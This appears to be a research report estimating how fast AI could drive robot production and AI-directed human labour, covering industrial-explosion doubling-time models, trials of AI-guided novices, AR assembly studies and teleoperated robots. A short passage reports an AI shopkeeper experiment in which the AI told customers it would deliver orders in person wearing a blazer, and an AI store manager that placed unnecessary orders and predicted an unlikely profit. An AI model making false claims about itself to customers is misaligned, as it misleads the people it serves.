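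Shenzhen, the electronics manufacturing centre in southern China, is the usual example of fast prototyping. Engineers there can visit a machine shop, a motor maker and a circuit-board factory in a day, and correct misunderstandings before the suppliers make any parts. EngineAI, a robot maker founded in Shenzhen in October 2023, had shown a full-size humanoid and a smaller one by the end of 2024.

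Suppose a bracket needs four corrections and each version takes two hours to cut. The corrections take four days with a local workshop that delivers the next day, and forty with a supplier that takes ten days, including quotes, queues and customs. Cutting takes eight hours in both cases, so the 36-day difference is organisational. Companies without a fast local workshop can avoid most of that delay by setting one up next to their engineers.

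Even a company close to its suppliers, in the middle of China's manufacturing region, can assemble robots faster than it can get precision parts. *Humanoid Robots in 2026* describes a production line in Foshan, about 100 kilometres from Shenzhen, where the robot maker Leju and a partner have assembled a humanoid every 30 minutes since March 2026. It reports that the supply of actuators, gearboxes and magnets limits the line. An AI that designed better robots would have to wait for the same parts.

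### How many generations a year?

AI-led teams could probably complete four to nine revisions of a hand or joint a year, each tested with a year's worth of bending. The range is this report's estimate, because nobody has published a measured rate for AI-led hardware development. Teams that rely on ordinary suppliers would be at the low end. Reaching the high end would require a workshop with spare capacity, a good stock of parts and almost no failed deliveries.

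A new generation of a whole robot would take longer, because changes to the hand affect the weight and wiring of the arm, and a heavier arm may need stronger shoulder motors. If three revisions have to be done in sequence, at 6 to 12 weeks each, a generation takes 18 to 36 weeks. That is about one and a half to three generations a year, compared with less than one for Figure and Boston Dynamics.

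Teams that kept the same screws, tendons and cables could go faster, because they wouldn't have to repeat every endurance test. A new artificial muscle or electronic skin would push the rate below the range, since nobody would have records of how it wears. A gear that only one supplier can make would also push it below the range if that supplier were fully booked for the next 14 months.

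## How fast robots could multiply once they work

Solving robot control would improve existing robots but wouldn't add new ones. In their 2025 Forethought essay on the industrial explosion, Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar counted fewer than 100,000 humanoids ever made and noted that the world's stock of robots of all kinds had taken six years to double. Going from 100,000 robots to 100 million takes ten doublings, which would take 60 years at that pace or ten years at one doubling a year.

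Davidson and Hadshar estimated how short the doubling time could become if machines built more machines with today's physical technology. Damon Binder did the same with a more detailed model. Both estimates assume that AI can already run robots as well as people run their own bodies, and that AI labour is cheap and plentiful. Neither includes evidence about when these assumptions will be true.

### Factories that make factories

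Davidson and Hadshar's preferred method compares what factories produce with what they cost:

doubling time = value of the physical capital / value it adds in a year

Value added is a factory's sales minus the materials and parts it buys. If a $1 billion factory adds $1 billion of value a year, and all of that value is new factories and machines, the stock of them doubles in a year.

Their page gives $2.6 billion of value added and $5.4 billion of capital for all US manufacturing in 2022, but both figures should be in trillions. Manufacturing's value added that year was $2,684.5 billion, according to US Bureau of Economic Analysis figures printed in the Economic Report of the President's *Gross domestic product (GDP) by industry* (2025). The bureau's capital figures, as reproduced in CEIC's *United States NIPA 2023*, show $579 billion of buildings and equipment in hotels and other accommodation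 alone, far more than the $5.4 billion given for all of manufacturing. The misprint doesn't affect the result, because both numbers are off by the same factor. Dividing $5.4 trillion by $2.68 trillion gives about two years.

That calculation treats new machines as idle until the stock has doubled. If they went to work immediately, the stock would grow at a continuously compounded rate of about 50 percent a year and double in 1.4 years. If 8 percent of the machines also wore out each year, doubling would take 1.7 years.

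A larger problem is that factories depend on capital outside manufacturing. The Federal Reserve's *Financial Accounts of the United States* (2024) put all American fixed assets at $85.9 trillion at the end of 2022, so manufacturing's share was about 6 percent. Much of the rest is housing, but it also includes the power stations, mines and roads that factories need.

Davidson and Hadshar make several adjustments to lower the doubling time from two years to one. Large factories often take more than a year to build, and the two-year calculation leaves out the wages of the people who make the new capital, which are roughly half of its cost. Both would lengthen the doubling time, but they expect running the factories day and night to shorten it by more. They then divide the doubling time by 2 to 4, because superhumanly capable AI would manage the factories better.

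Binder estimates a much smaller gain from better management in the third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), his LessWrong essay series. Plants at the 90th percentile get about 50 percent more output from the same inputs than average ones, but he thinks AI could close only about a third of that gap, because the rest reflects pricing, location and measurement errors. That leaves a gain of roughly 10 percent, and part of it only saves labour, which would be cheap by then. With his figure, the first method still gives a time much closer to two years than to one.

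### A robot that earns its own price

The other method asks how long a humanoid would take to pay for itself. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. Davidson and Hadshar multiply this by 3 because a robot can work day and night, and by 2 because AI would direct it as well as the most productive workers. The robot's work is then worth $240,000 a year. At a cost of $100,000, it pays for itself in five months. (Their summary table prints this fraction upside down.)

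But the $100,000 includes only a small charge for the factory, because today's makers spread a factory's cost over perhaps ten years of production. If the number of robots and factories has to double in one year, that year's robots must cover the whole cost, so the charge per robot is ten times as high. If f is the share of the robot's price that pays for factories and T is the doubling time in years, then

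$100,000 × (1 − f + 10f/T) = $240,000 × T

Davidson and Hadshar don't give a value for f, but solving the equation shows how much it matters:

| Share of the price that pays for factories | Doubling time |
|---|---|
| None | 5 months |
| 10% | 10 months |
| 20% | 13 months |
| 50% | 19 months |
| All of it | 24 months |

Building factories quickly also costs more. They therefore settle on one to two years, then halve it because they assume that half of a robot's cost is human office work, which AI would do almost for free. This again gives about a year or less.

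They rightly put less weight on this method, because it values robot labour at today's wages, even though a tenth robot in a workshop with one lathe adds very little. Binder's figures show how misleading payback time can be. He calculates that a $30,000 robot replacing labour at $30 an hour would pay for itself in six weeks, yet the automated economy in his model takes about a year to double.

Davidson and Hadshar's headline estimate is a doubling time of one year, but in their appendix they conclude that initial doublings would take "on the order of a few years". Solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have all doubled about every two years, though each drew on a much larger economy for parts and workers.

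They also expect the pace to increase as manufacturers gain experience. Judging by other industries, robots would become half as expensive and their growth rate would double after the number of robots had doubled one to five times. If that took three doublings and the first took a year, all three would take about 2.4 years. They think tiny self-replicating machines might eventually double in days or weeks, but that would require technology nobody has.

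### What every industry buys from the others

Binder's model includes the mines and power stations that the simpler calculations omit. It uses input-output tables, in which the US government records what each industry buys from every other. For example, they show how many dollars of electricity, ore and machining go into a dollar's worth of aluminium. Other tables show what equipment and buildings each industry needs, and how fast these wear out.

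Suppose an industry needs a dollar of capital to produce a dollar of output a year. It uses up 40 cents of each dollar of output as material and 10 cents to replace worn machines. If the remaining 50 cents is all reinvested as new capital, the industry grows at a continuous rate of 50% a year and doubles in 1.4 years.

With many industries, the calculation becomes

x = Ax + Dx + gBx

where x lists the output of every industry. A, D and B are tables of the materials, replacements and capital that each dollar of output requires. The model looks for the largest growth rate g at which some mix of industries can supply everything that all of them need. The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to find it.

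Today's economy can't grow like this because new factories would have no one to staff them. Americans therefore consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and most of the rest replaces worn-out capital. In the model, robots and computers are two more products the economy makes, so the number of workers is no longer fixed.

The first part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* applies this to 398 American industries. The doubling times below follow from its growth rates, with each row adding another complication to the one before:

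| | Present operating hours | Round the clock, with normal stoppages | No stoppages at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 1.1 years | 0.8 years | 0.5 years |
| Robots at $30,000, plus computers | 1.2 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Costlier mining and energy | 1.4 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Waits for buildings and equipment | 1.5 | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| Some output goes to consumers | 3.0 | 2.2 | 1.2 |

Binder expects a robot economy to fall between the last two columns. His doubling time of about a year, or well under two years with construction delays, therefore applies when the economy reinvests everything. He estimates that doubling would take 20 months if it reinvested half. Tables for other rich countries give similar results.

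In the fastest-growing economy, machinery rises from 1.1 percent of output today to 17.1 percent, and construction from 4.7 to 19.5 percent, while robot manufacturing makes up only 1.4 percent. So once robot control works, most of the effort goes into producing things other than the robots themselves.

In Binder's technical results, a tenfold rise in the cost of robots and chips lengthens the doubling time from 1.2 to 2.1 years at present operating hours, though he says that even a rise that large would not slow growth significantly. Poor durability could raise costs that much. If a $9,500 pair of hands lasted six weeks, as one source claimed of early Optimus hands, each robot would need about $82,000 worth of hands a year, almost three times Binder's price for the whole robot.

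In the model, if AI could do all the work with affordable, durable robots, the economy could double in a year or two rather than in decades using present manufacturing methods. The model doesn't test whether AI can do the work, and it adds up purchases by whole industries without checking that each specialized part is available.

### Getting there from today's economy

The real economy would start with too many shops and offices and too few machine makers. The second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* models how this mix would change, using 71 broader industries. In the model, an imaginary planner chooses where to invest, while people keep consuming as much as they do now.

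Machinery and metal production double within months, because they are small today. Electricity and other utilities are slowest, since they are already large and need a lot of capital to expand. Everything requires energy, so Binder uses utilities as a measure of the whole economy:

| Assumptions | Years until utilities double | Years until they quadruple |
|---|---|---|
| Present operating hours, no construction delays | 4.3 | 6.2 |
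| Round the clock, no construction delays | 2.4 | 3.8 |
| Round the clock, half-year delays, half of output invested | 4.3 | 6.6 |

The first doubling takes longest because the economy has to build the industries that build everything else. Tearing down existing buildings and machines for parts would save at most a few months, because most are either in use or, like houses, not much help in making machines.

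The number of robots grows faster than the economy as a whole. In the round-the-clock case, it starts at 100,000, passes 20 million around the fourth year, and reaches hundreds of millions by the eighth. For the first four years, it doubles about every six months. Growth can be this fast because the existing economy supplies the parts and factories for the first robots, so the robots don't have to reproduce themselves yet.

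Slow adoption would delay this transition, but perhaps not by much, because exponential growth makes up for a small start as long as people keep reinvesting. In a simpler version of the model, investing 13 percent of national income in automated production doubles total output in about five years, and investing only 0.1 percent doubles it in about twelve.

### Factories, machine tools and queues

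Most factories take one to two years to build, although Tesla finished its Shanghai plant in 168 days. Binder thinks robot crews working day and night could cut that to three to six months. He also points out that the delay matters less than it seems to, because builders install the last materials just before the factory opens, so on average the capital sits idle for only about half the construction time.

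Delays do limit how much better management and machines can help. In a simplified version of the model with one industry, the growth rate g satisfies

g = a × e^(−gL)

where a is the growth rate without delays and L is the delay in years. If a is 0.8 and L is one year, g is 0.49 and the economy doubles in 1.4 years. Making capital twice as productive raises a to 1.6, but g rises only to 0.75, so growth speeds up by about half. Binder still estimates that methods suited to cheap robot labour could bring the doubling time down to four to eight months. Some of the inputs to that estimate are Claude's engineering guesses, with no measurements behind them.

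He also counts only the time a factory takes to make a product, not the time customers wait in a queue. In his model, a power transformer therefore takes three months, although buyers may wait years. Leaving out the queue is reasonable when transformer makers have been growing as fast as their customers, but in the first years of a robot boom, the queue would delay new factories.

Machine tools pose the same problem. Binder accepts that they are in short supply, but his model groups the grinders that make gears with other machinery, so a large machinery budget doesn't guarantee enough of the right machines. Suppose each robot has 14 strain-wave gears and one grinding machine makes eight of their oval discs a day. One machine then supplies about 200 robots a year, so making 10 million robots a year would take about 50,000 machines. Makers could need fewer grinders if they formed the parts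 instead of cutting them, as Schaeffler plans to do.

A reader of *The AI Industrial Explosion* raised a similar concern about advanced chips, which come from a complex industry with long lead times. Binder replied that chips are a small part of the capital an automated economy needs, and that producing more of them can compensate for the long lead times. He conceded that he hadn't investigated this in detail and that the model might hide a bottleneck inside a larger industry.

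### Electricity and fuel

Fossil fuels can't supply many doublings. Binder estimates that 1,500 billion barrels of recoverable oil remain, and that doubling the world's capital stock by present methods would use 700 to 1,000 billion of them. Coal would last much longer, but burning that much would be catastrophic for the climate.

The model economy grows more slowly on clean electricity than on fossil fuels. At projected 2030 costs, with factories running round the clock and no construction delays, it doubles in 1.4 years on nuclear power, 1.5 on solar panels with four hours of battery storage, and 0.9 on fossil fuels. A reader objected that four hours of storage isn't nearly enough for reliable power, and Binder agreed. More batteries would slow growth further. Metals matter less, partly because aluminium can replace copper in most wiring.

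### Permits and the last few tasks

In his fastest estimates, Binder assumes that permits and other regulation take no time. He expects regulation to slow the build-out but not to stop it, because any state or country that banned the robots would see its neighbours get rich. The input-output tables can't support this political prediction, and his reasoning addresses only a complete ban. If most places took three years to approve a power station, the first doubling could take much longer even without a ban.

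He argues that if one task in 20 resisted automation, displaced workers could move to those tasks, and production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of workers. He thinks AI would probably have automated the remaining tasks by then.

The reply depends on people being able to move. The economists Jones and Tonetti model automation with a formula in which one kind of work can only partly replace another. In one simple version of such a formula,

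output = 1 / (0.95/a + 0.05/h)

where a is how much the automated tasks have grown and h is how much the human tasks have. If a is 10 but nobody joins the human tasks, h stays at 1 and output grows only 6.9-fold. If enough people switch for h to reach 10 as well, output also grows tenfold.

Many of the leftover tasks would probably be jobs that people do by feel, often at sites far from where the former office workers live. The share of work left to people would also limit growth. If it were a third, Binder's reasoning would allow only threefold growth before labour ran short, and an economy doubling every year would reach that point in about 19 months. Further growth would depend on automating more of the work, or on each remaining worker doing more with an AI giving instructions.

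## What happens when people work to AI instructions

Forethought's estimate for AI-directed labour assumes that instruction could roughly double each manual worker's output. There is some evidence on this, because people in factories, hospitals and warehouses already follow step-by-step instructions from computers. Little of that evidence comes from AI that monitors a person's work and chooses each instruction in response.

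### 153 novices in a biology laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest published trial of whether language models help novices with hands-on laboratory work. In the summer of 2025, the researchers gave 153 people with almost no laboratory experience 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. About half could use only the internet, and the rest could also use the best language models then available.

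Four of the 77 people with language models (5.2 percent) completed the core sequence of three of the five tasks, compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6 percent). With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. Hong and colleagues calculate that it had about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

The researchers later combined all five tasks in one statistical model and estimated that language models made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely. The interval around that estimate runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so language models may have had no effect or even made success less likely. People with language models did tend to get further, and at 21 of the 22 stages tracked, more of them succeeded than people without. The clearest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8 percent succeeded with language models and 55.3 percent without,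 though this difference narrowly missed statistical significance.

Experts and experienced forecasters had predicted that 27 percent of participants would complete the core sequence with language models and 12 percent without. One explanation for the disappointing result is that the work depends on tacit skill, which is hard to put into words. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model, perhaps because a video shows what the hands should do.

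But a lack of tacit skill can't explain every failure. The researchers had expected growing cells to be hard because it takes tacit skill, yet more than half of the novices managed it without AI. In another task, analysing genetic sequences, the language models often gave wrong answers, so some novices failed because the AI lacked knowledge. Newer models probably make fewer of these mistakes.

The trial also didn't test the kind of direction Shulman describes. No AI watched the participants, so they had to notice a problem themselves, stop, and know what to ask. Of those with language models, 40 percent never uploaded a photo. METR (2026), in an account by one of the trial's co-authors, warns that such trials may underestimate AI because people are slow to learn how to use it. Four new frontier models came out while the trial was running. The trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four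 more than a year, which may be why nobody seems to have published a similar one with 2026 models.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) sounds more positive. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* quotes AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* as saying that novices "can succeed at hard wet lab tasks" with a language model. This is consistent with Hong and colleagues' results, because some of their novices also succeeded, both with and without AI. To measure the benefit of AI, researchers need the success rates with and without it.

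### When the AI can see the work

*Human-AI Co-Embodied Intelligence for Scientific Experimentation and Manufacturing* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tests a headset much closer to Shulman's. It guides people who make microscopic devices in a cleanroom, a laboratory with almost no dust. Cameras in the headset film the work, and several AI models identify the current step, display the next one and point out mistakes. The advice draws on recordings of experts doing each step.

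Novices with only a manual hesitated, did steps in the wrong order and often failed to finish. With the headset, novices operated an etching machine as productively as a typical experienced user, and in another test they made a film of the right thickness on their first attempt. The system recognised four common kinds of mistake with an average accuracy of 96 percent. In one case it detected a setting of 100 watts for 10 seconds when the procedure required 50 watts for 30 seconds.

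The developers ran these tests themselves, and some of the team work for a technology company. They compared the system with a manual, not with a human instructor or a good video. The machines also do the most delicate part of the work. An etcher removes material at a rate that depends on its settings, so the novice mainly has to load it correctly and follow the steps in order. Scientific American's *AI-powered smart goggles are helping novice scientists perform like experts* describes a similar system, LabOS, whose goggles flash a warning when someone reaches for the wrong tube.

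Ultrasound is a harder test because the result depends more on how the user handles the probe. A slight tilt can lose the picture of the heart. Several products now analyse the picture live and give the user instructions for moving the probe.

Novices did very well in trials of two of these products. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* describes one in which eight nurses with no ultrasound experience took a short course and then scanned 240 patients. Experts judged 98.8 percent of the scans good enough to assess the heart's main pumping chamber. *Artificial Intelligence Empowers Novice Users to Acquire Diagnostic-Quality Echocardiography* reports the other trial, in which an expert and an AI-guided novice each scanned 240 patients and cardiologists found no significant difference in the main assessments.

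The second trial also shows how much the software did. Of the clips it recorded automatically when it rated the picture good enough, 99.7 percent were of diagnostic quality, compared with 40.5 percent of those that novices chose to record. However, the novices may have recorded manually mostly when a view was difficult.

Every novice in these two trials had AI guidance, so the trials don't show how well they would have done with the training alone. Studies that made this comparison had results less favorable to AI. In *Artificial Intelligence Assistance Does Not Provide Immediate Benefit*, novices took a median of 85 seconds to find a view of the abdomen with AI and 53 seconds without it. Experienced trainees also slowed down with AI, from 28 seconds to 44, and neither group got better pictures. *Artificial Intelligence Improves Apical Four-Chamber Window Quality in Experienced but Not Novice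 Users* (Lenning, Garrison and colleagues, 2026) found that AI improved heart pictures taken by ten experienced doctors but not those taken by 14 novices.

Both studies measured the immediate effect of a new tool, and users might learn to follow it better with practice. *Task-shifting to nonexperts using artificial intelligence-guided point-of-care ultrasound* covered 181 people in rural and remote communities. After a day in a laboratory and some online teaching, AI-guided staff got diagnostic pictures from 72 percent of attempts at one position on the chest and 55 percent at another. Practice clearly helped them, as the odds of a good scan were almost three times as high from a user's eleventh scan onwards as in the first ten.

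### Arrows on the workpiece

Engineers have tested guided assembly and repair for much longer, usually with augmented reality (AR), in which a headset or projector adds arrows and instructions to the worker's view. Most of these systems display steps that somebody wrote beforehand, so the tests measure the value of clear instructions more than that of a capable AI.

Some gains are large. In *Enhancing performance in bolt torque tightening* (2025), people used AR with a wrench that measured how hard they tightened each bolt. Their average time fell from 623 to 339 seconds, and the number of people who made a mistake fell from 23 to zero. *Augmented Reality in Maintenance* describes an experiment in which people aligned two engine parts using an arrow that shrank as the parts came into line and then disappeared. They aligned the parts 46.8 percent faster than with the same information on an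 ordinary screen, although they took slightly longer to find the parts. *Assembly Assistance System with Decision Trees and Ensemble Learning* cites a system that tracked workers' movements and cut the time for their first assembly of a product by 51 percent.

Other gains in speed are modest. In *Influences of Augmented Reality Assistance on Performance and Cognitive Loads*, AR reduced assembly time from about 160 to 131 seconds, but it cut the average number of mistakes from 1.78 to 0.29. *A Neurophysiological Evaluation of Cognitive Load during Augmented Reality Interactions* compared AR with paper instructions on two maintenance tasks. AR saved about four minutes out of 29 on the demanding task and almost nothing on the easy one.

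AR can also slow people down. *Comparing Human Factors for Augmented Reality Supported Single-User and Collaborative Repair Operations* tested 50 technical apprentices on repairs to industrial robots. They did similar repairs regularly but had never used AR, and they were faster with paper instructions than with a headset or a projector. They made few mistakes with any method, and found the AR inefficient because they didn't need so much guidance.

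| Task | Compared with | Speed with guidance |
|---|---|---|
| First assembly of a product | Paper | 2.0x |
| Aligning engine parts | Screen | 1.9x |
| Tightening bolts | Usual method | 1.8x |
| Assembly | Screen | 1.2x |
| Demanding maintenance | Paper | 1.2x |
| Easy maintenance | Paper | 1.0x |
| Robot repair by apprentices | Paper | Slower |
| Ultrasound of the abdomen by novices | No AI | 0.6x |

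Experience explains much of the difference. *Multi-Camera AR Guidance System for Surgical Instrument Handling and Assembly* (2026) tested 29 nurses who prepare instruments for surgery. They were faster overall with AR than with the usual paper manual, but the benefit went to those who had rarely used the instrument sets, and it disappeared somewhere between the fourth and sixth previous use. Someone who does the same job every day might therefore stop benefiting from this kind of guidance within a week, while someone who works on a different machine every day could benefit for years.

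*From Following to Understanding* (2025) cites research suggesting that people who follow augmented reality instructions step by step may be worse at noticing earlier mistakes, adapting to unexpected conditions and remembering what they did. An AI that watched the work could catch some of those mistakes, but the worker would still struggle if the AI misread the scene or the connection failed halfway through a repair.

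### Warehouses that tell workers where to walk

Software has directed warehouse workers' movements for decades. In voice-directed picking, a computer tells a worker through a headset which shelf to go to and how many items to take, and the worker reads out a number on the shelf to confirm the location. The worker keeps both hands free and doesn't have to look at a list.

In 2015, the logistics company DHL tried a visual version in the Netherlands, using smart glasses that showed workers the location and quantity of each item to pick. It reported that picking became 25 percent more efficient in a three-week pilot with ten workers. After trials at more sites, it put the average gain at 15 percent. These are the company's own figures, but they come from paid work rather than a short experiment. Pickers spend most of their shift walking, reaching and lifting, and instructions can shorten that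 time only by giving them a better route.

Employers can also use these systems to record how fast each person works and demand more speed. Amazon is the best-known example. A US Senate committee reported in 2024 that Amazon's warehouses had recorded over 30 percent more injuries than the industry average in 2023. Amazon disputes the committee's account. The New York Times reported in 2021 that turnover among Amazon's hourly workers was about 150 percent a year even before the pandemic, so the company was replacing the equivalent of its whole hourly workforce about every eight months.

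This doesn't show that instructions injure people. Amazon's warehouses also differ in their robots, goods and targets, and a system could give the same directions without setting a punishing pace. But an AI that could track every movement would make it much easier to set such a pace. Output might rise for a few months and then fall as experienced workers left or got hurt, and a one-afternoon trial would miss the later drop.

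### An AI that hires people

In 2025 Anthropic let Claude run a small shop in its San Francisco office, while people from the start-up Andon Labs restocked the shelves. Claude lost money, and at one point it told customers it would deliver their orders in person, wearing a blazer.

Andon Labs has since opened a real shop, Andon Market, in San Francisco. According to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*, the founders gave an AI agent called Luna $100,000, a three-year lease and the goal of making a profit. Luna advertised jobs, interviewed applicants and hired staff, but it made mistakes in their schedules and placed large, unnecessary orders. It predicted a profit within three months, which the founders thought unlikely.

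Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026) reports that Luna, an AI agent from Andon Labs, handles the store's stock, prices and suppliers, while human attendants greet customers and fill the shelves. Fortune (2026) describes a café where another Andon Labs agent screened applications, interviewed candidates by phone and hired a barista.

AI agents have recruited and managed people. But these agents do a manager's job, and workers don't need step-by-step instructions through an earpiece for tasks like restocking a shelf. The experiments don't show that AI direction makes workers more productive, because no human manager ran an identical shop for comparison.

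Online markets for errands have attracted more publicity. RentAHuman, which two software developers launched in February 2026, lets AI agents search for people by skill, location and price. JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026) reports the platform's claim that more than 776,000 people have signed up to work, a figure that doesn't show how many jobs were completed. A reporter who looked for work there for Ars Technica's *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026) earned nothing. heise online's *Rent a human* found that people had also posted requests, some of them nonsense that was probably meant to feed the excitement about AI agents.

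Rentahuman says customers have used it to take photographs in shops, pick up supplies and record household chores for training robots, and that it is trying out an AI-managed laundromat. The company doesn't say how many of these jobs an AI arranged without a person's help. The service is useful mainly because it finds someone in the right place, and most of the errands require very little skill.

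Laboratories provide a better example of people doing physical work for AI. In the cleanroom project, the AI planned how to make soft electrodes that record brain signals, and researchers carried out the plan. When one layer was hard to transfer, the AI suggested a different method, which worked. It also found the right settings for a coating with two measurements, compared with twelve for an exhaustive search.

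At the research institute Biohub, a protein team tests ideas that a group of AI agents proposed. John Pak, a scientist on the team, says in Biohub's *With no need for sleep or food* that the agents "gave us more work, in a sense", because there were more ideas to test. The team members were skilled and already knew how to do the experiments. Robotics research could adopt this arrangement immediately, but the number of good technicians would soon limit it.

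### How close this comes to doubling output

Three guided tasks in the table come close to the factor of 2 that Forethought assumes, but most of those studies measured people doing one unfamiliar task for a few minutes. If guidance makes such tasks 1.8 times as fast, but they take up only half of a shift and walking, waiting and lifting fill the rest, the worker's output rises by about 30 percent. With 1.3 in place of 2, the three factors behind the tenfold estimate would multiply to about 8, before accounting for any shortage of machinery.

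AI instructions may increase output more than they increase speed if they prevent expensive mistakes. In the bolt experiment, preventing a loose bolt that someone would have had to find and tighten later could matter more than the five minutes saved.

A very capable AI could also help with work that these experiments barely cover, such as diagnosing faults. If a technician spends three hours finding out why a machine has stopped and one hour repairing it, an AI that cut the diagnosis to half an hour would make the whole job 2.7 times as fast. So doubling the speed of work is plausible for some jobs, but there is no good evidence for it across manual work.

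There is better evidence that instruction lets beginners do jobs they couldn't otherwise do. The cleanroom novices and the nurses with ultrasound probes did useful work after hours or days of preparation instead of months or years, though they didn't outperform experts. Such quick preparation would matter a great deal if millions of office workers moved to manual jobs, even if guidance did little for the people already doing those jobs.

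### What still takes practice

As in the kitchen socket example, instructions help people more with knowing what to do next than with controlling force. They work well for setting up a machine or assembling an unfamiliar product. Ultrasound falls in between, because the software can assess the image but the user still has to learn how to move the probe.

Researchers could find out how much people learn from guidance by testing them without it. *WeldAR* (2026) did this with 24 novice welders, who practised with live AR feedback and with video lessons and also took tests without live feedback. A trial that lasted several months and also included experienced welders would show whether guidance raises the level people eventually reach or only gets them to the usual level sooner.

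### Consent, licences and blame

A worker who takes live instruction from an AI is also recorded on camera for the whole shift. In Germany, an employer needs the works council's agreement before introducing technology that can monitor employees' behaviour or performance. California requires large warehouse employers to tell workers about their quotas, and bans quotas that prevent them from taking breaks or using the toilet. The European Union's 2024 directive on platform work requires a person, not an algorithm, to decide whether to suspend or dismiss a platform worker. Rules like these would still allow AI direction, but they would slow its introduction and limit how hard an AI could push workers.

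Licensing is a stricter limit. In many places, only a qualified electrician may wire someone else's kitchen for money, no matter how well an AI instructs a novice. A company could have one electrician inspect the work of several guided novices, but the electrician would probably want to see the connections before the walls were plastered.

An AI agent can't legally be an employer or pay compensation, so a person or company has to take responsibility for it. Andon Labs does this by employing the shop's staff itself, with guaranteed pay. RentAHuman offers much weaker protection, because workers get paid only once the agent is fully satisfied with their proof, such as a photo. As JURIST notes, the agent usually works for a company or developer, but a worker may not know which one to complain to.

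If a socket installed by an AI-guided novice starts a fire, the injured person could blame the novice, the employer or the AI's developer. Employers are commonly liable for their employees' negligence at work, so their insurers would want to know how often guided novices make dangerous mistakes. Trials that last an afternoon can't detect faults that appear months later.

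## Remotely piloted robots as a bridge to autonomy

A robot that can't yet do a job alone can often do it under the remote control of a person, who may be in another country. Several companies want to sell that work now and automate it gradually. They record what the operators do, train the robot's policy on the recordings, and expect each operator to supervise more robots as the policy improves. Under this plan, customers would pay for much of the practice that robots need.

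Embodied AI (2026), a Swiss start-up, describes the plan in a press release for its wheeled factory robot, AIR. A person controls the robot from its first shift. The company's software learns from every run until the robot can do the job itself, "typically within a month", and the operator then stays available for anything new. This is a sales claim, and manufacturers are still testing the robot.

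### How much the operator controls

An operator using a robot to put a plug into a socket could set the angle of every robot joint, but this is slow and awkward. Most operators instead wear a virtual-reality headset and move their own hands, while software works out the joint angles. An operator with even less control might mark the socket on a camera image and leave the movement to the robot, or choose from three ways to grip the plug that the robot generates.

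When operators control less of a robot's movement, they have less to do, but the robot needs a better policy. The San Francisco Chronicle reported in 2019 that operators in Colombia sent Kiwibot's delivery robots in Berkeley new waypoints every 5 to 10 seconds. Because they didn't have to steer the robots continuously, each operator could handle up to three at once.

Robotaxi companies mostly give their remote staff even less control. Waymo says in *Advice, not control* (2026) that its agents don't watch the cars continuously. A car sends an agent a question when its software is uncertain, and the software can reject the answer. Tesla is an exception, because its staff can take over a robotaxi and drive it at up to 10 miles an hour, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), in which Senator Edward J. Markey's office collects seven companies' replies to his questions.

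### Delay, touch and a narrow view

Delay matters most when the operator controls every movement. Waymo reports a median one-way delay of 150 milliseconds for agents in the United States and 250 milliseconds for those abroad. If a robot arm had the same delays in each direction, and its operator took 200 milliseconds to react, the arm would keep moving for 0.5 seconds after touching something with an operator in the same country, or 0.7 seconds with one abroad.

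An arm with a stiffness of 10 newtons per millimetre must stop within 2 millimetres of contact to keep the force on a plug below 20 newtons. The operator in the same country could therefore approach the socket at no more than 4 millimetres a second, the one abroad at just under 3, and someone standing beside the robot at 10. A controller on the robot that makes the arm yield at a set force would avoid much of this slowdown, but it needs a good force sensor.

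Experiments also show that delays make remote control harder. At MIT in the 1960s, William Ferrell found that people controlling a remote arm with a delay of a second or more make a small movement, wait to see the result, then move again. In 2014, Xu and colleagues had 16 medical students use a surgical simulator with delays of up to a second. Performance suffered little at delays of up to 200 milliseconds but got steadily worse from about 300. For remote driving, Markey's office cites research suggesting that a 300-millisecond delay can be dangerous.

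Delays can also be much longer than average. May Mobility, another robotaxi company, reported an average one-way delay of 100 to 140 milliseconds but a worst case of 500 milliseconds. Several companies say their cars are designed to pull over if the connection fails, but a robot holding a full pan has no equally safe way to stop.

Operators make more errors when they cannot feel what the robot touches. In a 2002 experiment on surgical dissection, Wagner and colleagues found that people without force feedback pressed at least 50 percent harder on average and damaged tissue more than three times as often. They worked about as fast, however, so measuring only speed would not have revealed the problem.

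The operator's view is usually poor as well. The pilot of 1X's humanoid home robot, NEO, sees through two wide-angle cameras in its head, so the robot's arm can hide what its hand is doing in a low cupboard. SMARTmania's *Žehlení, zalévání i úklid* describes an early press test in which a person piloted every movement. NEO took more than a minute to fetch a bottle of water from the fridge and two minutes to fold one piece of clothing, and it almost fell over while closing a dishwasher. The test couldn't show how much of the difficulty was due to delay, touch and view, and how much to the robot's body.

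### How many robots one person can serve

If a robot needs help h times an hour for m minutes each time, one operator can serve at most

60 / (h × m)

robots. With two calls an hour of three minutes each, the limit is ten.

In practice it is lower, because robots sometimes call for help at the same time. If each robot calls at random, on average once per half hour of running, an operator with ten robots would take about five minutes to answer each call, and the robots would stand still for about a fifth of the time. With five robots, the average wait would be a little under a minute and a half. Sharing operators shortens the wait far more. If ten operators shared 50 robots, which is the same ratio, the average wait would be less than half a second, so a large company can staff its robots more cheaply than a small one.

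Fewer calls for help don't always reduce an operator's work. As a policy improves, it learns to handle the easy problems, so the remaining calls may take longer. If a robot's calls fell from two an hour to one every two hours, but each took 12 minutes instead of three, an operator could still serve no more than ten robots.

### Robotaxis

Waymo had about 70 remote agents on duty at any time in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or about one for every 43 cars. About half of the agents work in the Philippines, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). None of the seven companies that Senator Markey's office questioned would say how often their staff intervene.

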